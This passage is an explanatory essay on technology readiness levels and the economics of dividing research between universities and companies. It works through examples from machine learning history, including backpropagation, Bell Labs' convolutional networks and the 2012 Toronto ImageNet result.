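# Universities, companies and the early stages of machine learning research

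## What do technology readiness levels measure, and how did they come to describe who does which research?

A technology readiness level (TRL) measures how mature a technology is on a scale from 1 to 9. At level 1, somebody has observed and reported a basic principle, and at level 9, a complete system that uses the principle has worked in actual service. NASA developed the scale to judge which inventions it could rely on in a spacecraft. Research policymakers later also used it as a rough guide to who does which work, with universities at levels 1 to 3, intermediary institutes at 4 to 6, and companies at 7 to 9. This division is a policy convention and not part of NASA's scale.

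Aalto University's *Technology Readiness Level (TRL)* defines basic research as work that aims to expand universally applicable theoretical knowledge. Applied research seeks knowledge for a particular practical purpose. In machine learning, programs learn their behaviour from examples. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models. Frontier models are among the most capable of their time, and developers train them at very large scale.

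### From flight checks to a scale

In 1969, NASA's plans for a space station included a review of whether the technology was ready for the programme to begin, similar to the flight readiness review that engineers hold before a launch. NASA never built that station, but the idea survived, as *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) recounts in its history of the technology readiness scale. Stan Sadin of NASA drew up a first version of the scale, with seven levels, in 1974, according to the European Association of Research and Technology Organisations (EARTO, 2014).

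NASA had two reasons to want a scale. In the 1970s, its managers wanted to reuse the large stock of new technology left by the programmes of the 1960s, but too often the handover failed and a promising concept never reached a mission. When NASA compared its failures with its successes, it found that the successful projects had brought their technology close to flight readiness before handing it over. NASA had also begun to fund work that no mission had yet asked for, so managers needed a way to judge an invention's progress without a mission to prove it.

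Sadin, Povinelli and Rosen formally defined the seven levels in a 1989 paper. The levels replaced four looser labels: basic research, feasibility, development and demonstration. Héder points out that two details of the 1989 scheme disappeared from most later versions. First, the level a component needed before it could fly depended on its type. NASA could accept electronic circuits at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment, but a propulsion system needed level 6 and preferably 7. Second, NASA's general "base" research covered levels 1 to 4 and its focused programmes covered levels 3 to 7, so a technology could move from one to the other during levels 3 and 4.

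John Mankins, also at NASA, added levels 8 and 9 in the late 1980s, and NASA printed the nine-level version in its 1991 *Integrated Technology Plan*. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a short white paper, discusses each level, gives at least one example of it and notes what it costs to reach.

### The nine levels and what they cost

The table condenses the definitions and cost notes that Mankins gave.

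| Level | What exists at that level | Cost of getting there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, observed and reported | Very low; scientific research programmes pay |
| 2 | A concept or application, still speculative | Very low; scientific research programmes pay |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments that prove the concept | Low |
| 4 | Components that work together in a laboratory | Low to moderate; probably several times level 3 |
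| 5 | Components that work in a relevant environment | Moderate; probably several times level 4 |
| 6 | A model or prototype that works in a relevant environment | A fraction of level 7 on the ground, nearly the same in space |
| 7 | A system prototype that works in space | A significant fraction of level 8 |
| 8 | The actual system, complete and qualified for flight | Typically the highest |
| 9 | The actual system, proven in missions | Less than level 8 |

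Levels 1 to 3 make up early-stage research. Mankins's example of level 1 is a study of how a new fibre's strength varies with temperature. His example of level 2 is high-temperature superconductivity. Once physicists had observed it, engineers could think up uses for it in thin-film devices and telescope sensors, though no experiment yet supported those uses.

A hypothetical machine learning method, selective updating, could move through the same levels. At level 1, a doctoral student notices that late in training, most of a small network's parameters barely change from one step to the next. At level 2, she reasons that a training program could skip updating those parameters to save compute. At level 3, she trains a small image classifier on one machine with and without skipping, and finds that skipping gives the same accuracy with half the arithmetic.

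Levels 4 to 6 test the idea in combination with other components. Mankins's example of level 5 is a new solar-cell material that engineers build into a real array with power supplies and a supporting structure, then run in a vacuum chamber under simulated sunlight. Selective updating would reach level 4 once it ran inside an ordinary training program alongside the other techniques such programs use. Level 5 would require large, messy data and many processors working in parallel. At level 6, a team would use it to train an entire prototype language model, large enough for the results to be informative about a commercial one.

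At levels 7 to 9, the technology is tried in the conditions it was meant for. The Mars Pathfinder rover was a level 7 demonstration for later small rovers. For selective updating, level 7 might be a nearly full-size model that a company trains with the method and opens to a limited group of customers. At level 8, the finished frontier model passes its release tests. By level 9, the public has used it for a while and engineers have fixed the last faults that turned up in use. Mankins had planned upgrades start again at whatever level suited them, rather than keep the level 9 rating. The match between spacecraft and software is loose in places, and researchers have since built a version of the scale for machine learning.

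Mankins's cost notes describe "unique" cost, meaning what a technology adds to its developer's own costs. Levels 1 and 2 are cheap only in that sense. According to Héder, NASA's own salaried staff, universities and research laboratories had already paid for the underlying science. From level 3, each level costs "several times" as much as the one before, so if that means three times, level 5 costs nine times as much as level 3. A chief scientist at Boeing concluded in 2008 that most projects reach level 6 before the company has committed a tenth of the total funds.

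Research at the early levels is cheap enough to allow many attempts. In the 1991 plan, NASA aimed to give about a third of its space technology budget to the broad research base and to replace 15 to 20 per cent of the base's discipline research each year. At that rate, more than half of the projects running in a given year would have ended five years later.

### How the scale spread

The US Department of Defense was next to adopt the scale. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, looked into why weapons programmes ran so late and so far over budget. It scored the technologies that the department had taken on at levels from 2 to 9, and found that the immature ones caused most of the extra cost and delay. The auditors recommended that the department acquire nothing below level 7. In an interview with the podcast host Reichhelm, Mankins traced the Pentagon's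 adoption of the scale to a 1997 briefing with the same office.

The US Department of Defense specified what evidence supports each level. Its 2011 guidance, reproduced in MITRE's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, lists published research for level 1, laboratory measurements compared with predictions for level 3, and reports from operational testing for level 9. At level 6, the assessor must ask who performed the tests and how the test environment differed from the operational one. The European Space Agency adopted NASA's definitions in the mid-2000s, and in 2013 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 16290, a standard for space systems with three examples at every level.

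Up to this point the scale's users had built rockets or weapons, or supplied those who did. But in 2011 an expert group on "key enabling technologies", such as nanotechnology and photonics, recommended that the European Union apply the scale across its research funding. The group's members represented large industries, many of which already used the levels because space agencies and armed forces required it. The EU then wrote the levels into the calls for proposals of Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. Nanotechnology projects, for example, were to start at level 4 or 5 and aim for 6. Other parts of the programme, including health, did not use the scale.

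The European version replaced "space" with "operational environment", and for the key enabling technologies it expanded level 9 to include competitive manufacturing. It dropped most of the evidence requirements. EURAXESS, an EU information service for researchers, tells applicants that the level is self-declared and may differ from sector to sector. Héder considers this the main weakness of the European version. He gives the example of SHA-1, a method for producing digital fingerprints of files, which was sound when it appeared in the 1990s and had been at level 9. By 2015 processing power had become so cheap that forging a fingerprint cost around $100,000, which made the method obsolete, and the scale has no level for obsolete technology. Héder notes that the conditions software has to work in change all the time, unlike those in space, which hardly change.

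Funders still disagree about how far to rely on the levels. Clark (2025), a British technology minister, explained in *New Businesses*, a written answer to Parliament, that some of the UK's public research councils use TRLs to decide eligibility. Innovate UK, the agency that funds business innovation, does not, because there is no standard way to apply the levels across sectors.

### From maturity to institutions

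NASA divided work by level among its own departments. Its 1991 plan made the technology office responsible for early work, typically up to level 5. Offices in charge of flight programmes took on advanced development, and project offices handled full-scale development, launch and operations. Universities competed for funds from a budget line within the research base, but the plan gave them no levels of their own. Mankins's white paper mentions neither universities nor companies.

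The association between readiness levels and types of institution grew out of funding rules and diagrams, and official texts that assign numbered levels to institutions are hard to find. Funders first grouped the nine levels because most wanted fewer categories. According to EARTO, the OECD counted levels 1 to 3 as basic research, 3 to 5 as development, 6 and 7 as demonstration, and 8 and 9 as early deployment. The European Investment Bank used a different set of four groups. European state aid rules also let governments cover all the cost of fundamental research, half the cost of industrial research and a quarter of the cost of experimental development. Together, the groupings and the funding limits nearly determine which type of institution works at each level. An institution that depends on grants can afford research that grants fully cover, but only one with other income can pay the remaining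 cost of work near the market. Economists make a separate argument for the same division, based on who can profit from a discovery.

EARTO came closest to assigning numbered levels to different kinds of organisation. Its members are research and technology organisations, institutes that do contract research between academia and industry. It described them as working with academia at the lower levels and with industry at the higher ones, as most prominent from level 4 to level 7, and as supporting companies at levels 8 and 9. It also insisted that they add value at every level. EARTO was lobbying for these institutes, so it was arguing for their role as much as describing it. Its division also differs slightly from the usual shorthand, which assigns level 7 to companies.

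British documents describe the same division of work without the TRL numbers. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Bridging the valley of death* (2013) contains a diagram of three stages: the "research base" invents, a company or an intermediate institute develops the invention, and a company takes the product to market. The committee had in mind the Catapults, a network of intermediate institutes that Britain started in 2011 after the example of Germany's Fraunhofer institutes. In *Review of the Catapult network*, Hauser (2014) repeated his 2010 case for such centres, when he had called for a "translational infrastructure" to close the gap between universities and industry. The Catapult Network (2023) still describes its work as bridging that gap. More recently, Cambridge Industrial Innovation Policy's *UK Value Capture from Innovation* (2025) linked TRLs to institutions,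 observing that the UK's publications on emerging technologies suggest a focus on early TRLs and that universities dominate those publications.

Héder warned that if a funder pays one organisation only for levels 1 to 6 and another only for 6 to 9, the technology has to change hands in the middle. The investigations that produced and spread the scale had found that this was the wrong place. NASA handed technology over at level 7, and the American auditors wanted the Pentagon to wait until at least that level, because a recipient who takes over earlier inherits the riskiest and least predictable part of the work. Much of what the original team knows is also tacit and cannot be passed on in documents. Héder's objection applies most strongly to the boundary between institutes and companies. He accepted that work at level 1, and sometimes level 2, can happen elsewhere, when a technology is little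 more than an idea. Universities can therefore still work at the very start of the scale, but a university that stops at level 3 and passes on its results is more open to his criticism.

### The valley of death

Policymakers care about the middle of the scale because many technologies stall there for lack of funding from either research grants or company budgets. They call these levels the valley of death. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee described it as the point where a business has a working prototype but has not developed it enough to earn money from sales. The EU's expert group argued that Europe did well at low TRLs but brought too few of the results to level 9.

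The middle levels are hard to fund because each step costs several times the one before, according to Mankins's cost notes, and nobody yet knows whether the technology will work. The student who invented selective updating had a grant that paid for one machine. To test the method at level 5 or 6, she needs hundreds of processors and some engineers, and no company has much reason to believe that a saving on a small image classifier will hold up on a large language model. Witnesses told the committee about similar problems. Birmingham University warned that without money for proof of concept, universities may set up companies too early to qualify for business grants. Anne Glover, who runs a venture capital firm, explained that her fund had long assumed that no other investor would supply the next round of money, so it had avoided long-term risks.

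The expert group never asked how many technologies ought to cross, and wrote as if none should be lost. NASA, by contrast, deliberately ended projects every year. Héder calculated how many ideas would get from level 1 to level 9 if a fixed share dropped out at each of the eight steps. With 5 per cent lost each time, 66 per cent reach the end. With 10 per cent lost, 43 per cent do, and with 20 per cent lost, only 17 per cent do. The rates are invented, but they show how a modest loss at each step can add up to what looks like a chasm.

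Other critics dispute the idea that technologies develop along a single path with a single gap in it. EARTO noted that flaws found in pilot production can send a technology back to basic feasibility work. A funder who pays only for forward progress would cut off the money at that point. The University of Manchester told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that it disliked the phrase "valley of death" because commercial plans have to work at every stage, and sometimes at several at once. England's university funding council estimated that only 19 per cent of British patent applications originate in universities. By that measure most new technology starts in business, though the council added that ideas and people from universities inform much of it.

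In the interview with Reichhelm, Mankins called the move from level 1 to level 2 the hardest transition on the scale, harder than the famous valley at levels 4 to 6. This is one engineer's judgement, and he gave no figures to support it. His cost notes could not have revealed the difficulty, because they record only spending, and moving from an observed principle to an idea for using it costs almost nothing.

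## Why would universities take the early stages and companies the late ones?

Funding rules explain how universities came to work at levels 1 to 3, but not why they should. In 1945 a wartime science administrator argued that industry depends on basic research but will never do enough of it, and around 1960 two economists explained why. Neither argument shows where the work should happen, since a government could pay companies to do it. A 2008 model of scientists' pay and freedom was an attempt to answer that question.

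### Bush and the linear model

Vannevar Bush, an engineer, ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which coordinated American war research. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him how the government could support research in peacetime. Bush's reply, *Science The Endless Frontier* (1945), called basic research the "pacemaker of technological progress". It builds up the "scientific capital" that new products draw on. Nobody can predict what a particular study will yield, but some will prove useful, often in a field far from the original one.

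Bush wanted basic science done in universities and endowed institutes because scientists there had more freedom and felt less commercial pressure. He wrote that companies had "preconceived goals" and that basic science seldom made satisfactory progress in industrial laboratories, with some notable exceptions. He also worried that spending was shifting towards applied research. Between 1930 and 1940 industry and government raised their research spending from $140 million to $309 million, almost all of it applied, while spending by universities and the institutes rose from $25.2 million to $35.5 million. Bush asked for a federal programme of about $10 million a year, rising to $50 million, and in 1950 Congress created the National Science Foundation.

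Later writers credited Bush with the linear model of innovation, in which basic research leads to applied research and development, and these lead to production and diffusion. Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, observed that nobody had ever documented the model's precise source. The historian David Edgerton, in *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy*, dates the model to the 1980s, when academics put it forward as an account of past policy. Bush's own text fits the model only in part. He wrote that new products rest on principles that come out of pure research, but he described penicillin's move from the laboratory to mass production as teamwork between universities, government and drug companies. According to Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, Bush also believed that applied research drives out pure research wherever the two mix, which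 is a reason to house them apart.

Bush used examples, mostly from medicine, to argue that industry depends on basic research, but in other cases the technology came first. The economist Richard Nelson studied one such case, the transistor. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006), he recalled that William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had predicted. The surprise led Shockley to a new theory of semiconductors and a Nobel Prize. Both the device and the theory that followed it came from a company.

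*The End of the Line*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, acknowledges that the linear model is easier to refute than to replace. The case for universities requires only the weaker claim that some valuable products depend on earlier work whose use nobody could foresee, and the history of the transistor is consistent with that claim.

### Who profits from a discovery

Nelson argued in 1959 that a company funds a project if it expects to earn more than it spends, while society should want the project if the total benefit exceeds the cost, whoever receives the benefit. The two tests agree only if the company captures all the value. Economists call the share of the value that a discoverer can capture "appropriability".

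Nelson illustrated the problem with Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera. Pasteur happened to give some chickens a weak culture, and they fell ill and recovered. To avoid wasting them, he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, but they stayed healthy, and he changed his plans to find out why. A poultry company that had paid for the work could not have planned for this result, and most of the eventual benefit, in vaccines for people and livestock, would have gone to others. Nelson concluded that basic research suits companies with many kinds of product, because an unforeseen result is more likely to fit one of them.

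Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described the problem in general terms by treating research as the production of information. Information is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge its worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. The doctoral student who invented selective updating would face this difficulty. To interest a company in her method, she would have to explain that a training program can leave most parameters unchanged late in training, and the company could then use the method without her.

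Patents let a company capture only part of the value of its research. Arrow gave the example of a discovery that a certain metal resists heat. A patent holder could charge people who use the metal in hot places, but could hardly charge an inventor who hears of the result and tests related metals. Basic research serves mostly as an input to other people's research, so its discoverer captures the smallest share of its value. A company can still profit from a result by keeping it secret, but then everyone else has to choose their next experiment without it. Arrow thought this was especially harmful at the start of a line of research, when nobody knows which approach is best and it makes sense to try many and drop the weak ones as results come in.

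Risk also discourages companies from investing in research. Nobody sells insurance against failed research, because it would weaken the researchers' incentive to succeed. The nearest substitute is a large corporation with many small projects. Arrow expected companies to underinvest in all research and most of all in basic research. He concluded that governments or other bodies outside the profit system would have to pay for it.

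Nelson's and Arrow's arguments differ on whether large companies would solve the problem. Nelson thought that a company with a wide range of products and little competition could wait for a discovery to become useful. Arrow showed that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an outsider does. Suppose a much cheaper process would raise a monopolist's profit from 60 to 100. The monopolist would gain 40, while an inventor who licensed the same process to a competitive industry could collect the full 100. This comparison does not account for the difficulty of capturing an invention's value, which may be smaller for a monopolist.

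The appropriability argument has held up only partly. Companies did more than 22 per cent of basic research in the United States between 1993 and 1997, by the National Science Foundation's definition. Nelson also admitted that he had been wrong in 1959 to assume that nobody could patent the findings of basic research. By 2006, patent offices and courts had allowed patents on a good deal of science, including isolated genes. He still thought such patents were harmful, because they let one owner decide who may work on a problem.

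The argument also leaves open which institution should do the research, since a government could subsidise companies that underinvest. Nelson's answer was that universities do more to make their findings public, but a government could require subsidised companies to publish. He later called it incomplete to explain universities only by market failure, because that explanation covers what companies do badly and little of what universities do well.

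### Freedom against direction

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, gave a reason for having universities that would hold even if inventors could patent every idea. Scientists like to choose their own problems and will accept lower pay to do so. A university commits to letting them choose. A company cannot promise this, because its owner can always overrule the scientists, for example by buying equipment that suits only one kind of experiment. The company therefore has to pay more, but it can assign them all to the most valuable task.

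Their example is a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. At the last stage, salaries are tiny compared with $10 billion, and the main concern is keeping scientists from leaving to work on projects of their own. At the first stage, there may be one chance in a thousand that the other nine will succeed, so success at that stage is worth only about $10 million. It then matters whether a scientist costs $200,000 a year in a company or $100,000 in a university.

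In the model, a project has a fixed number of stages and yields a product worth V if all of them succeed. At each stage a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative strategy, which does not advance the project. She learns which one she prefers only after seeing the idea, and she prefers the practical one with probability α. Following the strategy she likes less costs her z, measured in money. She could earn R in another occupation.

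A university pays her R and lets her choose, so she does the practical work only a fraction α of the time. A company always makes her do it and must pay R + (1 − α)z, where the extra amount covers the expected cost of being directed. Let Π stand for the value of reaching the next stage. At the final stage, Π is simply V. The expected payoffs are:

- in a company: pΠ − R − (1 − α)z
- in a university: αpΠ − R

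Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − α)(pΠ − z), so the company does better whenever pΠ is greater than z. Direction changes what the scientist does only in the fraction 1 − α of cases where she would have preferred the alternative. In each of those cases, the company pays z for an extra chance p of winning Π.

Π grows as the project advances, because fewer stages remain at which it can fail and there are fewer wages left to pay. So once the rule favours a company at some stage, it favours one at every later stage, and the project changes hands only once. Aghion and his co-authors proved that this remains true if some stages are harder than others. If a late stage is so hard that it belongs in a university, the stage before it does too, because the low chance of success at the late stage lowers the value of reaching it. They also showed that a project with enough stages can never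 be profitable if a company has to run all of it, since the chance of reaching V shrinks towards zero while the wage bill does not.

### A six-stage example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a project has six stages, with p = 0.6, α = 0.5, z = 10 and R = 0.2. The stages are not readiness levels, though both are steps towards use. A university pays 0.2 and a company pays 0.2 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.2. The calculation starts at the last stage and works backwards, since each stage's value depends on the next.

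With a final value of 100, pΠ at stage 6 is 60, well above 10, so the stage belongs in a company and is worth 60 − 5.2 = 54.8. At stage 5, pΠ is 0.6 × 54.8 = 32.9, so that stage also belongs in a company. At stage 3, pΠ is 6.8, below 10, so the stage is worth more in a university. The table gives the results for every stage with final values of 100 and 200.

| Stage | pΠ if V = 100 | Better place | Value of the stage | pΠ if V = 200 | Better place | Value of the stage |
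|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.0 | Company | 54.8 | 120.0 | Company | 114.8 |
| 5 | 32.9 | Company | 27.7 | 68.9 | Company | 63.7 |
| 4 | 16.6 | Company | 11.4 | 38.2 | Company | 33.0 |
| 3 | 6.8 | University | 3.2 | 19.8 | Company | 14.6 |
| 2 | 1.9 | University | 0.77 | 8.8 | University | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.46 | University | 0.03 | 2.5 | University | 1.05 |

Doubling the prize moves stage 3 from universities to companies. Universities still matter at a prize of 200, because a company running all six stages would expect to lose about 3. If the prize is above about 216, universities keep only stage 1, and above about 369 they keep no stages. Companies should take over earlier stages as the prize grows, so a company doing early-stage research is not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

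The rule describes the best arrangement for society, but companies may take over research sooner. Aghion and his co-authors imagined a university office that sells an idea as soon as any company will pay something for it. They had in mind the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let American universities patent discoveries made with federal money. Patents granted to university scientists rose from 500 in 1982 to more than 3,100 in 1998.

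With a prize of 100, a company would buy the six-stage project at stage 3, where it can expect to make 1.6. That stage would be worth 3.2 if a university ran it. The loss lowers the value of stage 1 from 0.03 to about −0.11, so a funder who foresaw the early sale would never start the project.

In a larger example in the paper, a team can hire as many scientists as it likes at each of eight stages. The best arrangement puts the first three stages in universities, and the whole project succeeds 7.8 per cent of the time. If companies take over from stage 2, it succeeds 4.4 per cent of the time, because at company wages the company hires only about two scientists for that stage.

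### What the result depends on

The six-stage example exaggerates the gap in pay, since its company pays 26 times as much as its university. Aghion and his co-authors cite a 2004 study by Scott Stern, who compared job offers made to the same new biology PhDs and found a difference of roughly 20 to 30 per cent. The size of the gap matters because universities can keep a project going that no company would start only if αz is greater than R. If companies pay 25 per cent more, academics must choose the useful strategy more than four times in five to meet that condition. Otherwise a company gets more useful work for its money, even at the higher wage.

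The authors replied that Stern could observe only people willing to consider both kinds of job, and that some scientists would not join a company at any price. They also noted that the model leaves out the salaries of the managers who direct the research.

Their best reply is that the alternative strategy may not be a waste of time. In an extended version of the model, a scientist who follows her own interest sometimes finds an idea that opens new lines of research. A company should then take over only when pΠ exceeds z plus the expected value of those new lines, which is a stricter rule. In the example with a prize of 200, stage 3 would return to universities if that expected value exceeded 9.8. That is a large amount, since the six-stage project itself is worth only about 1 at the outset. They also cite a study of 49 companies backed by venture capital, only one of which changed its core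 business between its first business plan and three years after going public. They called this evidence suggestive but not a sharp test of their theory.

All of this assumes that academics stay free to choose. A funder that pushes them towards practical work has to pay more for it than a company would. To make every academic in the example choose the practical strategy, a funder would have to offer a bonus of 10, which half of them would collect for doing what they would have done anyway. That costs 10 per scientist, against 5.2 in a company. Mild incentives can still be worthwhile if they sway only the scientists who hardly mind switching. Academics who follow citations or grant calls may have lost some of the freedom that made them cheap to employ, and what they now choose to work on is an empirical question.

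Companies sometimes give employees freedom too. The paper mentions that 3M and Google let some of them spend a day a week on their own interests. Its explanation is that a manager has to spend effort to learn which strategy is better, and the effort is not worth it when the prize is distant. As Π grows, managers supervise more closely. On this account, an industrial laboratory can resemble a university while its work is far from any product, but the resemblance should fade as the product gets closer.

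A less obvious assumption is that scientists have similar tastes, so that most of them prefer the same strategy at any given stage. If their tastes were completely independent, a university could hire twice as many people and expect half of them to do the practical work. In the example, each useful scientist would then cost 0.4, and universities would be the better choice at all six stages. The handover from university to company therefore depends on scientists' tastes being similar to some degree.

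The model also assumes that wages are the only cost and are the same at every stage, although Mankins's notes show costs rising severalfold from level 3 onwards. Adding equipment that costs the same in either place doesn't affect the comparison between them, but it lowers the value of every earlier stage, and the project may no longer be worth doing. In the example, once equipment costs more than 4.8 per scientist, no stage would pay in a university and not in a company, because the saving on wages is too small to make up for the equipment time that academics spend on the alternative strategy. A company that already owns the equipment has a further advantage, so the handover happens earlier.

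This premise looks weakest for research that needs a lot of compute. Bush saw a version of this problem in 1945, when he listed research that needs expensive facilities among the areas that would require government support.

The model also assumes that universities publish whatever they do not sell, and that a company which buys an idea keeps it to itself. If companies publish early results, academics can pursue the side branches that the company ignores, and an early handover does less damage. Publishing may even suit the companies. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that a company can use its competitors' findings only if it does research of its own, so open knowledge may raise research spending, whereas Nelson and Arrow expected it to lower spending. But if universities patent their results or keep them secret, the early stages lose the free circulation of results that Arrow thought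 they needed most.

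## Did machine learning ever follow this division?

In 2012 a machine learning researcher could still sum up the division of labour by saying that academia explores and industry builds. On that view, universities reward work that is new or beats the best earlier result, whether or not anyone has a use for it yet, so academics spread out across as many ideas as they can. Companies need to make money, so they pick a method and turn it into a product and then a business. They did not always pick the newest method, and a tip for engineers that circulated on Twitter that summer was to read a few recent papers, find the simple method they all claimed to beat, and use that.

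The view fits some of the field's main methods well and others badly. Nobody scored these methods for readiness when they were new, so any level assigned to them now is approximate.

### Backpropagation and the people who kept it going

A neural network is a model made of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. Backpropagation is a method for calculating how to adjust the weights during training, and nearly every modern model depends on it.

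Suppose a network is a chain of two weights, 2 and 3. An input of 1 becomes 2 after the first weight and 6 after the second. If the right answer is 5, the output is too high by 1. A small increase in the second weight would raise the output by twice that increase, because the signal reaching that weight is 2. The same increase in the first weight would raise the output by three times the increase, because the second weight multiplies the change by 3. Training therefore lowers both weights, and the first one more. Backpropagation finds all these sensitivities in one pass from the output back to the input, whereas testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each.

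Engineers had the mathematics long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a history of the field, lists work from the early 1960s on controlling systems with many stages. Some of that work came from companies. Henry Kelley was at the aircraft maker Grumman in 1960 when he published a method for calculating flight paths. The first efficient general version appeared in Seppo Linnainmaa's master's thesis of 1970, which did not mention neural networks. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) credits Paul Werbos with a more formal statement in 1974 and names David Parker, in 1985, as one of several people who reinvented the method.

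*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) credits David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who worked at the University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon University, with formally introducing backpropagation in 1986. Hinton, however, told Mitchell in an interview for *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the field's history, that his group had not invented the method but had shown that it could learn useful representations.

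Hinton's evidence was an experiment with 112 facts about family trees, each made up of a person, a relationship and a second person. He trained a network on 104 of them to predict the second person from the first person and the relationship, and kept 8 for testing. The network turned each name into a list of six numbers. When Hinton inspected the numbers, he found that they stood for sensible properties, such as a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family. One of the referees for *Nature* later told him that this example had persuaded them to accept the paper. The experiment was a proof of concept on a tiny problem, about level 3.

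Apart from a few uses such as reading handwriting, the method stalled for a quarter of a century. Hinton now thinks that it mostly lacked data and compute, but he and his colleagues did not know that at the time. Few researchers kept working on it. Hinton listed Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Jürgen Schmidhuber, himself and a few others, and said that MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had nobody. That can only be true of the earlier years, because Andrew Ng's group at Stanford was presenting work on training neural networks with graphics chips by 2008. LeCun spent the 1990s at a company, so even this short list was not all academics.

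Most university departments did not want neural networks, but universities protected a handful of researchers whom nobody could order to stop. The freedom that Aghion and his co-authors described helped because these few had different tastes from their colleagues. Hinton's doctoral supervisor at Edinburgh spent five years urging him to give the subject up. Around 2012 or 2013, Hinton's own department at Toronto refused to hire Ruslan Salakhutdinov, one of his best former students, because it thought it already had its quota of neural network people. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) gives universities broader credit. It describes bursts of industrial investment in AI separated by long gaps in which academic laboratories carried on, which comes close to saying that universities kept neural networks alive.

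### Bell Labs

LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto before he joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories in 1988. There he developed convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and use the same weights at every position. A network that learns to recognise a stroke in one corner can therefore recognise it in another, and it has far fewer weights to learn. The layout resembles one that Kunihiko Fukushima proposed in 1980 at the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. In 1989 LeCun's team used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes from real American mail, which put the work at about level 4 or 5. By 1996 banks were using the team's networks to read cheques, which is level 9.

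A single company, AT&T, had thus taken the method from proof of concept to product in about seven years. AT&T could also profit from the method because it owned NCR, which sold machines to banks, from 1991 to 1996. Nelson had expected basic research to suit companies with many kinds of product, and AT&T was such a company.

The support vector machine, the main rival to neural networks, came out of the same laboratory. It separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik showed how to curve the boundary with little extra computation. Vapnik had worked out the straight-line version at a state research institute in Moscow in the 1960s.

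Here the usual roles were almost reversed. The company did the early-stage work, and academics at Dortmund and National Taiwan University wrote much of the free software that spread the method around the world. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a 2018 interview in which Hinton said that support vector machines had beaten backpropagation at recognising handwritten digits, and that the machine learning community then lost interest in backpropagation. The banks went on using it. The scale does not record whether researchers are still interested in a technology, so a technology can be at level 9 in one trade after most researchers have given up on it.

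Bell Labs did its work more than 20 years before the tech companies' hiring of the 2010s, so even then universities were not alone in doing early-stage research. But Bell Labs was unusual, and the National Academies note that many similar laboratories later turned to shorter-term development.

### Toronto in 2012

Hinton's group made its first breakthrough in speech. In 2009 it showed that neural networks could do slightly better than the best existing technology at acoustic modelling, the step that matches recorded sound to units of speech. Researchers had millions of examples to train on because DARPA, the US military's research agency, had paid for large data sets for comparing systems. The speech groups at IBM, Microsoft and Google all switched to neural networks and wrote a joint paper with the Toronto group. Android phones began using the method in 2012.

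That same year Toronto entered a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li had started. LeCun, by then at New York University, had already seen that a neural network could win it, but none of his students or postdocs would take it on. Hinton was reluctant, but his student Ilya Sutskever insisted. Another student, Alex Krizhevsky, wrote the code for two Nvidia graphics chips (GPUs), which Hinton bought and Krizhevsky kept in his bedroom. The best systems had levelled off at an error rate of about 25 per cent, counting an error when the right label was not among a system's top five guesses. Krizhevsky's network had an error rate of 15 or 16 per cent.

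At this point the case fits the convention almost perfectly. The work was cheap, and no company had thought it worth doing. Convolutional networks had been used to read cheques for 16 years, but on ordinary photographs they were at about level 4. Mankins expected technologies upgraded for a new use to start again lower on the scale.

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever then set up a company, DNNresearch, purely to sell it. They auctioned it from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe, with bids from Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, a London AI start-up. Hinton told Mitchell that they stopped the bidding at $44 million because they already knew they wanted to work with Jeff Dean at Google. The University of Toronto announced the sale on 12 March 2013 in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013). According to the university's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, Google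 had recently given Hinton's group $600,000, and the deal let him divide his time between the university and Google.

In the auction, Google paid for three people who knew how to make the method work. Their knowledge was tacit, the kind that Héder said is lost when work is handed over in documents. The method itself was already public, so Baidu and Microsoft could use it without paying anyone. By the middle of 2013, Google was already using the Toronto approach to let people search their own photographs.

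The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago treats the sale as the start of a wider move of AI research from universities to large technology companies, but ties between the two were older. In *Focus on the future, learn from the past*, Andrew Ng recalled that small experiments at Stanford convinced him to start Google Brain, Google's neural network team, by showing that a range of models improved as they grew. Universities also remained competitive for a time. Andrew Zisserman of Oxford, a leading sceptic, conceded after the contest, and within about a year his group was building better networks than Toronto's.

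### Word vectors and residual networks

Google Research's *Jeffrey Dean*, a page on the company's chief scientist, lists the research advances he contributed to and the products they affected. One of the earliest is word2vec, which Google published in 2013. This shallow neural network learns a list of numbers for each word by predicting which words occur near each other, so words with similar uses get similar numbers. Google released the code, and researchers elsewhere began using it almost immediately.

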